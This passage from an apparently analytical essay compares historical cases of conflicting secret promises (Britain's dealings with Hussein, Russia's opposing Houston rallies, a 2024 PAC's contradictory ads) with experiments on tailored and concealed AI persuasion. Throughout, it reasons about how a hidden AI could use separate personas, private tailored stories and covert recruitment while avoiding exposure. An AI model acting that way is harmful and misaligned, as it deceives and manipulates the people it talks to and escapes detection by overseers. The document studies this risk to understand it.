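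In *Publication of the Secret Treaties*, issued on 22 November, Trotsky (1917) described secret diplomacy as a tool that a "propertied minority" needed to deceive the majority. Publishing the treaties fulfilled an obligation his party had taken on in opposition. He had no particular interest in helping Hussein. The government newspaper *Izvestiya* began printing the documents on 23 November.

Philips Price, a correspondent in Petrograd, translated the documents through the night and telegraphed them to the *Manchester Guardian*. Far Outliers' *The Guardian's Bolshevist Scoop, November 1917* (2005) dates the newspaper's first reports to the end of November. On 1 December The Spectator (1917) reported a scheme to partition Asiatic Turkey, but warned that the documents "may or may not be authentic". The *Guardian* printed fuller translations from 12 December. It did not publish the Russian memorandum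 summarising the partition until 19 January 1918, according to *The Secret Agreements* (Buxton, 1918), a sixpenny pamphlet that collected the texts.

The memorandum made the agreement look worse than it was in one respect. In the version that Buxton reprinted, Russia, France and Britain would decide the future of Palestine among themselves. The British pointed out in 1939 that the agreement itself also required them to consult Hussein. People who learn of a secret from someone else's summary may be mistaken about part of its content, even if they are right that it exists.

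Britain had to tell Russia the terms of the partition to keep it in the agreement. Russia therefore held evidence against Britain, and people who wanted to use that evidence gained control of it in the revolution. An AI that made its promises separately and needed no partner to agree to them might leave no such evidence with anyone else, although its own logs could also be used against it.

### What Britain told Hussein

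Hussein was already suspicious of Britain. The historian Isaiah Friedman describes an April 1917 meeting at which Hussein complained to a British officer that Britain was breaking its promises. Hussein said he had a letter from McMahon "giving him the whole of Syria and Mesopotamia", which was more than McMahon had written.

The Ottomans made sure Hussein heard about Britain's agreement with France. Jemal Pasha, their commander in Syria, alluded to it in a speech at Beirut on 30 November 1917, warning that Britain and France would leave Hussein with effective power only in the Hejaz, the region around Mecca. The memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library records that the speech left Hussein "violently disturbed". In 1939 the Arab representatives said he had learned of the agreement by accident, eighteen months after Britain signed it.

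In January 1918 Commander David Hogarth, of the Arab Bureau, the British intelligence office in Cairo, came to reassure Hussein about the Balfour Declaration. Hogarth told him that Britain would support Jewish settlement in Palestine as far as this was compatible with "the freedom of the existing population both economic and political". The declaration had promised to protect only civil and religious rights. Hussein had therefore received a private explanation of the declaration that was more generous to the Arabs than its public text.

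Hogarth reported that Hussein would not accept an independent Jewish state in Palestine, and that he had not been instructed to warn Hussein that Britain contemplated one. Whether Britain did contemplate one is disputed. David Lloyd George, prime minister at the time, later told a royal commission that Palestine was to become a Jewish commonwealth if Jews became a majority there. The Lord Chancellor rejected this interpretation in 1939.

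Historians disagree about how Hussein took the message. Friedman thinks the conversations showed that the declaration did not trouble Hussein. Charles D. Smith has accused Friedman and Kedourie of misrepresenting the documents on this point. Hogarth gave little weight to Hussein's ready assent to Jewish settlement because he thought the king probably knew nothing about Palestine's economy.

Hussein had also asked about the agreement with France. On 8 February 1918 Lieutenant Colonel Bassett, the acting British agent at Jeddah, sent him the Foreign Office's answer, which treated the revelations as an Ottoman attempt to create mistrust between the Arabs and Britain. The Ottomans were trying to do that, but the agreement was real. The Foreign Office knew what it had signed, so confusion hardly explains this letter, though it may explain much of what happened in 1915 and 1916.

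Britain gave more assurances in 1918. In June it told seven Arab notables in Cairo that it recognised the complete independence of areas that the Arabs had themselves freed, and that government elsewhere should rest on the consent of the governed. In October General Allenby told Hussein's son Faisal that the Allies were "in honour bound" to seek a settlement that the peoples concerned wanted. In November Britain and France jointly declared that they were fighting for the "complete and definite emancipation" of the peoples under Ottoman rule. Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, said this declaration was meant to quiet the Arabs and to stop France from annexing any part of Syria.

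### Why the revolt continued

By the time Hussein heard of the agreement, he had been fighting the Ottomans for a year and a half. They were now urging him to abandon Britain, but he had rebelled against them and would have had to trust them with his life. Britain supplied his gold and weapons, and in December 1917 its army captured Jerusalem. Leaving the alliance looked more dangerous than staying in it, whether he believed the British denials or just found it useful to act as though he did.

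Hussein maintained his claims. In August 1918 he sent Sir Reginald Wingate, McMahon's successor, what he called a translation of his agreement with Britain, and threatened to abdicate if Britain did not honour it. The Foreign Office could find no such agreement in its files. In a note now in the Qatar Digital Library, its officials judged that Hussein had repeated his opening demands of July 1915, including some that Britain had rejected, but thought that he probably believed his own version. They admitted that Britain had never put its commitments to him into a single statement signed by both sides, as it had for two other Arabian rulers. Wingate reminded London of Hussein's "loyalty to our alliance" and suggested another message to reassure him.

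As the war in the region was ending, Hussein complained again, this time that the arrangements in Palestine and Syria were "fatal to his interests", according to a telegram in the Qatar Digital Library. But Britain no longer needed his army after the Ottomans signed an armistice on 30 October. He could have done the most damage by withdrawing earlier, when it was also most dangerous for him.

The final settlement was worse for Hussein than the secret agreement. In 1920 France drove Faisal out of Damascus and took control of the Syrian interior, which was supposed to become an Arab state. Britain got Palestine, which the original plan had made international (Tell 2017, *Sykes-Picot Agreement*). Hussein refused to ratify the peace treaty with Germany, and in 1921 said that he could not sign a document "assigning Palestine to the Zionists and Syria to foreigners". Britain had stopped paying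 his subsidy in 1920. In 1924 it withdrew its support, and his rival Ibn Saud conquered his kingdom. The broken promises troubled Britain's relations with the Arabs for decades, but Britain kept Hussein's help while it was fighting the Ottomans.

### Putting the promises side by side

Some of the allies did deal with each other directly. In January 1919 Faisal and the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann signed an agreement to cooperate on a Jewish homeland in Palestine. Faisal mistakenly believed the homeland would lie within the Arab kingdom, and the agreement never took effect. As with Picot's visit, the two sides met without discovering how much their expectations differed.

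In 1923 Lord Grey, who had been Foreign Secretary when McMahon wrote to Hussein, asked the government to publish all its wartime pledges "side by side" and to admit any inconsistencies. The government did not publish the full correspondence until 1939. That year's committee had the letters, the later assurances and an agreed set of corrections to the translation. After four meetings its members still could not agree on what McMahon had promised, although the British conceded that the Arab case had "greater force than has appeared hitherto". Comparing pledges works well when they flatly contradict each other, as they did over advisers, but it worked badly on Palestine because McMahon had been vague enough for each side to keep its own reading.

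Hussein also knew throughout that he was dealing with Britain, an advantage that the allies of a hidden AI might lack. Britain hid some of its aims and promises, but not its part in the revolt, so when the Russian documents appeared, it was clear that Britain had made both promises. If an AI had approached Hussein and Picot through two unconnected personas, the same documents would have shown them only that two apparently unrelated parties had made conflicting promises.

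Britain also benefited from being known to its allies. Hussein could write to ask for an explanation, and Britain could send an officer he knew to reassure him. An AI working through separate personas could also reassure each ally privately, but no persona could explain away the conflict between the stories without admitting a connection to the others.

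## Opposite messages to opposed groups: Houston in 2016 and the US election of 2024

Britain made its conflicting promises in its own name. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, working from St Petersburg, addressed two groups in Texas that were hostile to each other, using pages with different names that both sounded like American organizations. In 2024 an American campaign group portrayed Kamala Harris in opposite ways to Arab and Jewish voters, but put its own name on both messages. Reporters caught that contradiction in about a day, whereas more than a year passed before anyone publicly connected the Russian pages.

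### Two rallies at one mosque

The agency's Facebook pages took almost every side in American politics. Heart of Texas mixed posts about secession, guns and barbecue with posts against immigrants and Muslims, and eventually had over 250,000 followers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Users shared its posts 4.8 million times, more than those of any other Facebook page the agency ran, according to The Texas Tribune. United Muslims of America had over 325,000 followers. Each page had its own cover cause, but the agency's real aim was to set Americans against each other.

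Heart of Texas called a rally to "Stop Islamization of Texas" for noon on Saturday 21 May 2016, outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, which had recently opened a library. United Muslims of America called a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The agency bought Facebook ads for both rallies, and the ads for each did not mention the other. Nearly 15,000 people saw the ads, according to *Russia's social media efforts in 2016 were not just false but inflammatory* (Kruzel, 2017). The Senate committee put the total cost of promoting the two events at $200.

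Very few of those people came. The Houston Press, a local newspaper, counted a dozen on the Heart of Texas side and about 50 counter-protesters across the street. AboutIslam's *Texans Rally to Support Islamic Center* puts the numbers at 10 and more than 50. David Michael Smith of the Houston Socialist Movement, who helped bring out the counter-protesters, later told the television station KHOU that about 135 had come.

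Kruzel describes the counter-protesters as followers of United Muslims of America, but University of Texas researchers heard a different account when they interviewed counter-protesters, local organizers and journalists. According to Hendrix (2021), *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, the interviewees said that activists had seen the Heart of Texas page and brought out as many as 100 people through existing networks. Organizers may exaggerate their own role, but neither the Houston Press nor AboutIslam mentioned United Muslims of America in its report on the protest, which would be surprising if the group's page had drawn the counter-protesters.

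The agency's pages therefore directly drew about a dozen people. The larger crowd came to oppose that dozen, and might have come even if the agency had never invented a Muslim organization. Brad Limov, one of the Texas researchers, concluded that getting people to act takes more than an appeal on social media, even from a page with a quarter of a million likes.

Facebook did help bring people out by showing who else was going. Nobody on either side could verify who ran the pages, but interviewees said people decided to go after recognizing names and affiliations among those who had signed up, including members of neo-Nazi groups. The visible list made the rally believable even though its organizers were anonymous, which a private message to each follower could not have done.

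Houston is also a reason to treat the larger numbers with caution. Facebook eventually found about 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted, and 62,500 accounts had marked that they would attend one. But the company had no data on which events took place, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook: Russian agents created 129 US election events*.

### Why the two crowds learned nothing from each other

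For an hour or more, people who had heard opposite stories stood within shouting distance of each other. They had an excellent opportunity to compare those stories, but the encounter exposed nothing.

The main reason is that the conflict seemed to need no explanation. If two members of Friends of the Bay discovered that the society had told them incompatible things, they would wonder why. But people in Houston thought they knew why those who feared Islam and those who wanted to defend Muslims had come to the same mosque at the same time, and they expected opponents to contradict each other. Even the matching hour, which might otherwise suggest a common organizer, is normal for a protest and a counter-protest.

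The groups also had little chance to talk, because police kept them on opposite sides of the street. The Houston Press reporter noticed only one pause in the shouting, when a woman with a bullhorn asked for respect for the military veterans among the counter-protesters, and a man in a "White Lives Matter" shirt thanked them for their service.

A longer conversation would probably not have helped, because nothing in the two invitations pointed to St Petersburg. A Heart of Texas follower could have said he had seen the rally on Facebook, and most counter-protesters could have named local activists they knew. Anyone who had come because of United Muslims of America could only have named another Facebook page, with different followers and the opposite opinions.

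Two clues suggested that something was odd. The organizers of the Heart of Texas rally never appeared, and one person who came told a local journalist that this was bewildering. An unfamiliar Muslim organization was also advertising a counter-protest, although the Islamic center had refused to organize one. The center's lawyer, Faisal Shah, explained that a counter-protest would have given the hate group a bigger audience and endangered people. The danger was real, since Heart of Texas had encouraged its followers to bring legal firearms and one man came with an AR-15 rifle.

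A curious reporter could have started there, but the Texas researchers' interviewees thought that local journalists were interested in the confrontation and not in who had called it. Even a reporter who found that nobody knew the people behind United Muslims of America would have had grounds to doubt only that page. To expose the agency, the reporter would also have needed a reason to connect the page with Heart of Texas, its apparent enemy.

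### How Facebook's records connected the pages

Facebook had the records that connected them, but did not know what to look for. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the Senate committee on 1 November 2017 that the company had disabled about 5.8 million fake accounts in the United States in October 2016, but that its automated tools did not yet reflect any knowledge of fake accounts that specialized in social and political issues. His testimony is included in Burr and Warner's *Opening Statements* (2017).

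After the election, press reports and statements by members of Congress suggested that Russians might have misused Facebook's advertising tools, and the company began to investigate. It found fake accounts that it linked to the agency. These had bought more than 3,000 ads for about $100,000 to promote roughly 120 pages. The Senate committee found that the agency had paid for almost all the ads in rubles. Stretch called currency a weak signal on its own, which is fair, but payment in rubles is more suspicious when the advertiser claims to be a Texan secessionist.

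Facebook announced the discovery in early September 2017 and gave the ads to Congress and to the special counsel investigating Russian interference. In October, KHOU reported, citing CNN, that Heart of Texas was Russian. On 1 November, seventeen months after the rallies and almost a year after the election, the Senate committee's chairman, Richard Burr, displayed the two Houston ads together.

Investigators identified the agency behind both ads from its accounts and purchases. Nobody had inferred a common source from the contradiction between the ads, though one might hope that contradictory stories would expose the principal behind them. The contradiction became evidence of the agency's intentions only after investigators had identified it.

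The delay gave the agency time to use the method again. The Senate committee found that in November 2016 the agency organized one rally in New York to support President-elect Donald Trump and another, at about the same time, to protest against him.

### Two versions of Kamala Harris

The campaign group in 2024 was Future Coalition PAC, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections but has to report its donors. It registered on 3 July, according to ProPublica's *Future Coalition Pac (Fc Pac)*. Its money came from a single $3 million donation on 16 August, which The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* traces to a nonprofit called Building America's Future. The nonprofit did not have to name its own donors, but HuffPost's *Elon Musk Helped Fund The Most Cynical Super PAC* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Musk, who was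 then campaigning for Trump, was one of them.

In early September the PAC began advertising in parts of Michigan where many Arab and Muslim Americans live. Many of them were angry about American support for Israel's war in Gaza. The PAC wrote its ads as if it admired Harris, praising her for standing with Israel, promising that she always would, and calling her Jewish husband, Doug Emhoff, her "top adviser". It also sent flyers and text messages to thousands of Arab Americans in the state. Al Jazeera's *How Republican-linked ads stir Israel tensions to undermine Kamala Harris* (2024) quotes a local political consultant, Hussein Dabajeh, saying that some voters thought these came from Harris's own campaign.

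On 18 September the PAC began running the opposite message in parts of Pennsylvania with large Jewish communities, including suburbs of Pittsburgh. There it accused Harris of "pandering to Palestine", supporting the denial of weapons to Israel and sympathizing with antisemitic protesters. In one ad it called her "two-faced".

Harris planned to continue almost all American aid to Israel, but she had supported President Biden's decision to withhold 2,000-pound bombs and had expressed sympathy for Palestinians in Gaza. The PAC could have written different but accurate ads for Michigan and Pennsylvania by using one half of this record in each state. Instead, it described her in the two states in ways that could not both be true.

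Harris also tailored her message. In the same week, her campaign was running ads about human suffering in Gaza for Arab and Muslim voters in Michigan. The PAC used those ads in Pennsylvania as evidence against her. Its own campaign was open to the same tactic of telling one group of voters what another group was hearing.

The Russian agency wanted a quarrel, so it needed its two groups to do opposite things. The PAC wanted both of its audiences to give Harris fewer votes. An AI seeking help with one project from people who disagreed with each other would be in much the same position as the PAC.

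### How reporters caught it in a day

HuffPost reported the Michigan ads first. According to Arab News' *Republicans focus on Muslim voters with ads spotlighting Harris' support for Israel* (2024), it was known by 4 September that the ads were aimed at postcodes including those of Dearborn, a city with an Arab majority. Several platforms publish ad libraries, searchable records of each sponsor's political ads that usually include estimates of what the sponsor spent and where the ads ran. On 13 September CNN used Google's library to report that the PAC had spent nearly $60,000 on YouTube ads for Michigan.

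The New York Times had meanwhile connected the PAC to Republicans, partly through a careless link on the PAC's website. The Forward's *Republican PAC blankets Michigan with ads touting Kamala Harris' pro-Israel credentials* reports that the link led to the YouTube channel of another group, whose leaders were prominent Trump allies. The PAC replaced the link shortly after the Times published its article on 12 September.

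When the PAC started its Pennsylvania ads six days later, reporters were already watching it. A journalist at Jewish Insider found the new ads in Facebook's library and the next day was asking political strategists about the contradiction for the article *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris' Israel record*. The journalist did not need a leak, or voters in Dearborn and Pittsburgh to compare ads, because Facebook had filed both sets under the same sponsor's name.

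404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* identified the targeted postcodes in both states from data that Snapchat publishes. The *Final 2024 Report* (2024) of Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship found 44 of the PAC's ads on Facebook and Instagram that mentioned a presidential candidate. It estimated that the PAC had spent $338,578 on these ads and that they had been shown 20.8 million times. Many people will have seen the same ad repeatedly.

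Election filings show that the PAC spent money both for and against Harris. For 1 October alone, ProPublica's *Future Coalition Pac (Fc Pac) Independent Expenditures* lists $245,566 in support of her and $71,429 against her. The summary at the top of the page lists most of the PAC's spending, $1,057,841, as "supporting Kamala Harris". Anyone who relied on that line, or on a program that added up the labels, would have thought the PAC supported her. To see what it was doing, a person had to watch the ads and know who lived in those postcodes.

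The records also survived what may have been attempts by the PAC to remove traces of its activity. At the end of September, it opened a new Facebook page as "FC PAC". The old page disappeared, though the Syracuse researchers could not tell whether the PAC or Facebook had removed it, and the PAC later took down its website. But the ads stayed in Facebook's library, and the researchers connected the two pages through a shared email address, telephone number and website.

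All of this depended on what the companies chose to publish. The Syracuse researchers point out that no rule required Facebook's owner, Meta, to share its data, and they could not track ads on TikTok, Google, YouTube or Snapchat in the same way. Ad libraries don't include flyers or text messages, so reporters learned of those only because recipients passed them on, much as Mrs. Barr told Congress about her edited speech. Companies often store chatbot conversations, but nobody publishes a searchable library of them.

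### Why the listeners did not do it themselves

Nobody in either case seems to have discovered the common source by talking to the other side. People rarely ask their opponents whether to trust an invitation, and they have reason to discount the answer if they do. In 2024 the two groups also lived in different states. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist in Michigan, came closest to an accidental comparison when he told Jewish Insider that he had seen the ads meant for Muslim voters. Targeting by postcode reaches everyone who lives there, including people outside the intended audience, a risk that a private conversation avoids.

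Arab and Jewish Americans were not enemies in the way the two Houston crowds were. Al Jazeera pointed out that Arab American voters had overwhelmingly backed Jewish candidates such as Bernie Sanders. Once reporters had shown them the opposing messages, leaders from both communities objected. Maya Berry of the Arab American Institute called the ads both antisemitic and anti-Arab, and Halie Soifer of the Jewish Democratic Council of America accused the PAC of turning minority communities against each other.

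But an ordinary listener could see both messages and still believe the one aimed at him. He learns from the contradiction that the PAC was misleading somebody, but an Arab voter who already thought Harris too close to Israel could easily conclude that it was misleading the Jewish voters in Pennsylvania. Dabajeh was not fooled by the ads, and still thought that they highlighted "a record that's actually true". Opposed groups are convenient for a hidden principal because they seldom compare stories and because each expects the other to be wrong.

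### Whether exposure changed anything

Future Coalition PAC launched the Pennsylvania ads after the Times had tied it to Republicans, so being exposed did not deter it from adding a second, contradictory message. The PAC had spent nearly $530,000 when Jewish Insider first reported the contradiction. By the time Jewish Insider published *Future Coalition PAC continues to air inflammatory ads targeting Harris' Israel record*, the PAC had spent nearly $1.6 million and was running new ads of both kinds. The Syracuse researchers found it still active in late October. Its messages stayed the same, though its name, website and one link changed.

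Future Coalition PAC was under little pressure to stop sending opposite messages. Its supporters were its donors, who presumably knew what they were paying for, and it had no members who might resign. It was not asking voters to trust its name, which few of them can have known. An AI adviser that depended on its listener's trust would have more to lose from doing the same.

No one has measured how the ads affected votes, or whether news of the contradiction reversed any of that effect. Jim Zogby, the founder of the Arab American Institute, thought the campaign "very smart" and complained that Democrats had no response. Larry Ceisler, a Democratic operative in Pennsylvania, expected little effect because the voters concerned already knew where Harris stood. Harris's loss does not settle who was right. Researchers can use experiments to estimate how well tailored messages persuade in general,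 but not to determine what happened in Dearborn in 2024.

In the Russian case, exposure at least led Facebook to remove the agency's pages. The agency already had some experience with removals. When Facebook took down its page "Black Matters US" in 2016, the agency opened a replacement called "BM".

No one has measured how the revelation that the pages were Russian affected their followers either. Most may never have learned that they had followed a Russian page. Arizona Public Radio's *How Russian-Backed Agitation Online Spilled Into The Real World In 2016* (2017) reports that the technology companies demurred when a congressman pressed them at the November 2017 hearings on whether they would notify users who had seen Russian material. Stretch argued that this would be technically difficult because Facebook had estimated its totals by modelling. One Houston counter-protester learned of the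 Russian involvement from seeing a photograph of the rally on the front page of the New York Times.

That counter-protester laughed at having been fooled, but thought the origin of the rally "immaterial", because opposing hateful people was right in any case. The Islamic center took a similar view in 2017, calling the rally an unfortunate event that was now in the past, "regardless of who was behind it". The Texas researchers admitted that they could not answer whether being duped into taking part matters to a person whose motives were real. They had interviewed counter-protesters but none of the anti-Islam protesters, who had more reason to feel foolish.

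The counter-protesters were untroubled when they learned the truth because the Russian agency had never asked them to give up anything, so they had no reason to feel betrayed. It wanted people in Houston to shout at their opponents, which they were willing to do anyway. In 1939, by contrast, many anti-fascists left their Communist allies because Moscow's new line required them to give up the fight against Hitler.

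Activists in Washington were angrier in 2018, but mainly at Facebook. Several groups were planning a protest against the white nationalist Jason Kessler when it emerged that they had been sharing a Facebook event with an operative of the agency. Facebook deleted the event. Andrew Batcher, one of the organizers, complained that this made them look like Russian pawns, when they had done the organizing themselves.

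## Experiments with tailored and concealed persuasion by AI

Nobody could tell whether the opposite ads about Kamala Harris changed any votes, because nobody knew how the same people would have voted without them. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears which message, and several teams have now done so with AI chatbots. The idea of private stories assumes that a reason written for one person persuades him better than a reason written for everyone, and that an AI can persuade people while hiding what it wants. The teams' results bear on both assumptions.

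### How much it helps to know the listener

The result people usually cite in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had participants debate either another person or OpenAI's model GPT-4, and gave some of the human and AI opponents personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant came to agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without it. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human 64 percent of the time.

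This comparison mixes two advantages, since GPT-4 was both a machine and better informed. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of the information. Without it, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent over a human opponent, too little to distinguish from chance. The information raised them by a further 49 percent. The team first reported that this further increase was statistically significant, but in *Author Correction* (2026) they acknowledged a calculation error and withdrew the claim. The data are compatible with anything from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase, and the researchers think their groups were probably too small to tell. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from personal information.

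*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a much larger test, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers tailored the persuasion in three ways. In the simplest, they put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party. In the third, they trained a separate model to pick, from a batch of possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant.

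Taken together, these methods moved people's agreement by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none ever added more than one point. The estimate is precise enough to show that tailoring helps a little. But telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points more than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Knowing a person's opinions, reasons and background therefore added about as much persuasion as one or two more factual claims, and the best models could make more than 25 in a conversation.

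The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A gain as small as the one in the larger study is well within the corrected range of the smaller one. The different units also exaggerate the contrast, because the smaller study reports the odds that someone ends up at a higher level of agreement, while the larger one reports how many points the average person moves. A 49 percent increase in odds would still be a much bigger effect, but with so few debates in each group, the increase may be mostly noise.

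The design of the experiments may explain some of what is left. A chatbot given no personal information can still learn about people from their messages. A householder who dislikes the harbour because of the noise will probably say so in his first message, and any competent model will then address noise. Both experiments therefore measured how much advance information added to what the model learned during the conversation. Conversations in the larger study averaged seven exchanges, which gave the supposedly untailored models plenty of time to adapt.

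*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests one possible reason why the number of claims an AI makes matters so much, which is that a person who hears more arguments is more likely to hear the one he is most open to. If so, an AI can partly replace tailoring with a larger number of claims. This would suit an honest campaigner better than a hidden principal, because a message that gives every reason to oppose the harbour also shows the birdwatcher what the fisherman is being told.

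Fitting arguments to people's values has not worked better than fitting them to their opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, models that recast their case in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than models told only to be persuasive. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election, and had an AI answer the specific claim each person described. One version of the AI also tailored its answers to the person's values. Both versions reduced people's confidence in their claims, with no significant difference between them. Both answered each person's own claim, so the results don't show how well a single rebuttal for everyone would have worked.

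These results count against the expectation that a private story tailored to one person will be especially persuasive. But the experimenters gave their models less freedom than a hidden principal would have. They fixed the conclusion in advance, assigned people to it more or less at random, and let the model tailor only the arguments for it. The shipowner can also tailor the request, because he doesn't need the birdwatcher and the fisherman to reach the same conclusion. He can ask the birdwatcher to file an objection about nests and the fisherman to attend a hearing about moorings, choosing for each man something he already nearly wants to do. None of these experiments measured the value of tailoring both the request and the reasons.

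### Opinions and actions

There is indirect evidence that matching the request to the person could matter a good deal. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

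Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, or across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds and the worst way to get signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points. A model that could choose freely among all the techniques added the most, 23.7 points.

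Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures rose mainly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense, because people who disagree with a petition have to change their minds before they will sign it, while those who agree may only need to be asked.

A recruiter would therefore do well to look for people who already agree and leave opponents alone. Earlier fronts worked this way. The American League for Peace and Democracy attracted people who already opposed fascism, and Heart of Texas attracted people who already disliked Islam. An AI adviser with access to its users' opinions could identify such people privately, one at a time. Personal information might be most useful for deciding whom to ask for what. The experiments on tailoring could not detect this use because they did not let the model choose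 its listeners.

Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans* had little to lose, since they were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave Save the Children about 7 pence more when persuaded by canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and about 21 pence more when persuaded by an AI. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on leaking a document or deliberately losing a permit application, and it would be rash to assume that results from such small donations extend to crimes.

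The same researchers also pitted AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders who relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more, with little contribution from a deep understanding of the particular listener.

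Participants could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A lone listener is therefore a poor safeguard against a principal's false private story, even after hearing all of it.

However, the AI's influence mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared. This doesn't matter to a principal that only needs a signature the same day, but one that wants an ally next year has to keep talking to him, as a chatbot that people use every day could do.

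### When the persuasion is hidden

In most of these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a subject with a partner who plainly took a side. The models in the petition experiments were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, but their aim must have been fairly clear, since each conversation was about one petition and was followed by an invitation to sign it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a much better test of hidden persuasion. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to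 persuade them.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely attitudes are spread), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the stealth chatbot would move a person from the exact middle to just past the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts come to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

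Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right about elections. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. But a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, cannot interrupt people who have no interest in politics, so it can persuade them only if they start a conversation.

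The result also counts against one version of the private-story idea, in which a trusted adviser gradually persuades its user through occasional remarks and well-chosen facts. People who worry about hidden AI persuasion often have something like this in mind. In a two-month test, this approach had about a tenth of the effect of one frank conversation.

But the average effect may be the wrong measure for a hidden principal that, unlike a candidate for office, needs only a few people. One percentage point is ten people in every thousand. That would be plenty for the shipowner if any ten would do, but if he needed the one official who handles harbour permits, that official would have only about one chance in a hundred of being among them. So if the effect is real, stealth persuasion of this strength might help a principal that talks to millions and takes whoever responds, but it would seldom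 persuade a particular person chosen in advance.

The chatbot also had a harder task than a sensible recruiter would choose. It argued against its users' existing views, waited for them to raise the subject, and tried to change an opinion on economic policy, whereas a recruiter would pick people who were already sympathetic, raise the subject himself, and ask for a specific act. The petition experiments suggest that picking sympathetic people and asking for a specific act both matter a lot. An average effect close to zero can also hide large effects on a few people, and some ChatGPT users have acted on strange beliefs they formed over long private conversations.

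The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 also doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone. The open conversation was devoted to persuasion and came after the weeks of ordinary use, so people had less time to forget it. The hidden arguments came up occasionally over eight weeks, while people used the chatbot for other things. An open chatbot that raised the policy just as rarely might have been little more persuasive than the hidden one.

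More importantly, a persuader can hide its aim while arguing openly. Friends of the Bay campaigned openly and hid only the shipowner, and an AI adviser could hide only its reason for giving the advice. The stealth chatbot also hid that it was arguing, so it lost the ability to argue at length, which is what makes these systems persuasive.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A true story with a concealed purpose fits neither category neatly, because the birdwatcher can check everything he hears about the nests and still not know why he is being told it.

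In an online shopping experiment, chatbots were less persuasive when they had to hide that they were persuading. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had chatbots steer shoppers towards sponsored products. When they labelled these products "Sponsored" and warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some of these products, 55.5 percent still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When they instead told the chatbot to conceal its persuasion, the figure fell to 40.7 percent. The likeliest explanation is that the chatbot had to leave out much of its sales pitch to avoid sounding like it was selling.

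*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment, run in July 2026 with 1,500 people, in which the same chatbot argued for the same policies in every group and only the notice shown to participants differed. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants were told that it meant to persuade them. Together with the shopping experiment, this suggests that hiding its aim helps an AI only while it can still argue at full strength. The AI would be most persuasive as an adviser that argues hard and whose listener believes the advice is for his own good. None of these experiments tests that situation, because people need more than one conversation to come to trust an adviser.

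Such an adviser would not need to pretend to be human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, though a language model wrote every reply. Those who thought they were talking to an AI saw little point in trying to persuade it, so they argued back less and changed their minds more. The effect may be weaker on subjects where people have more at stake than they do in when to exercise.

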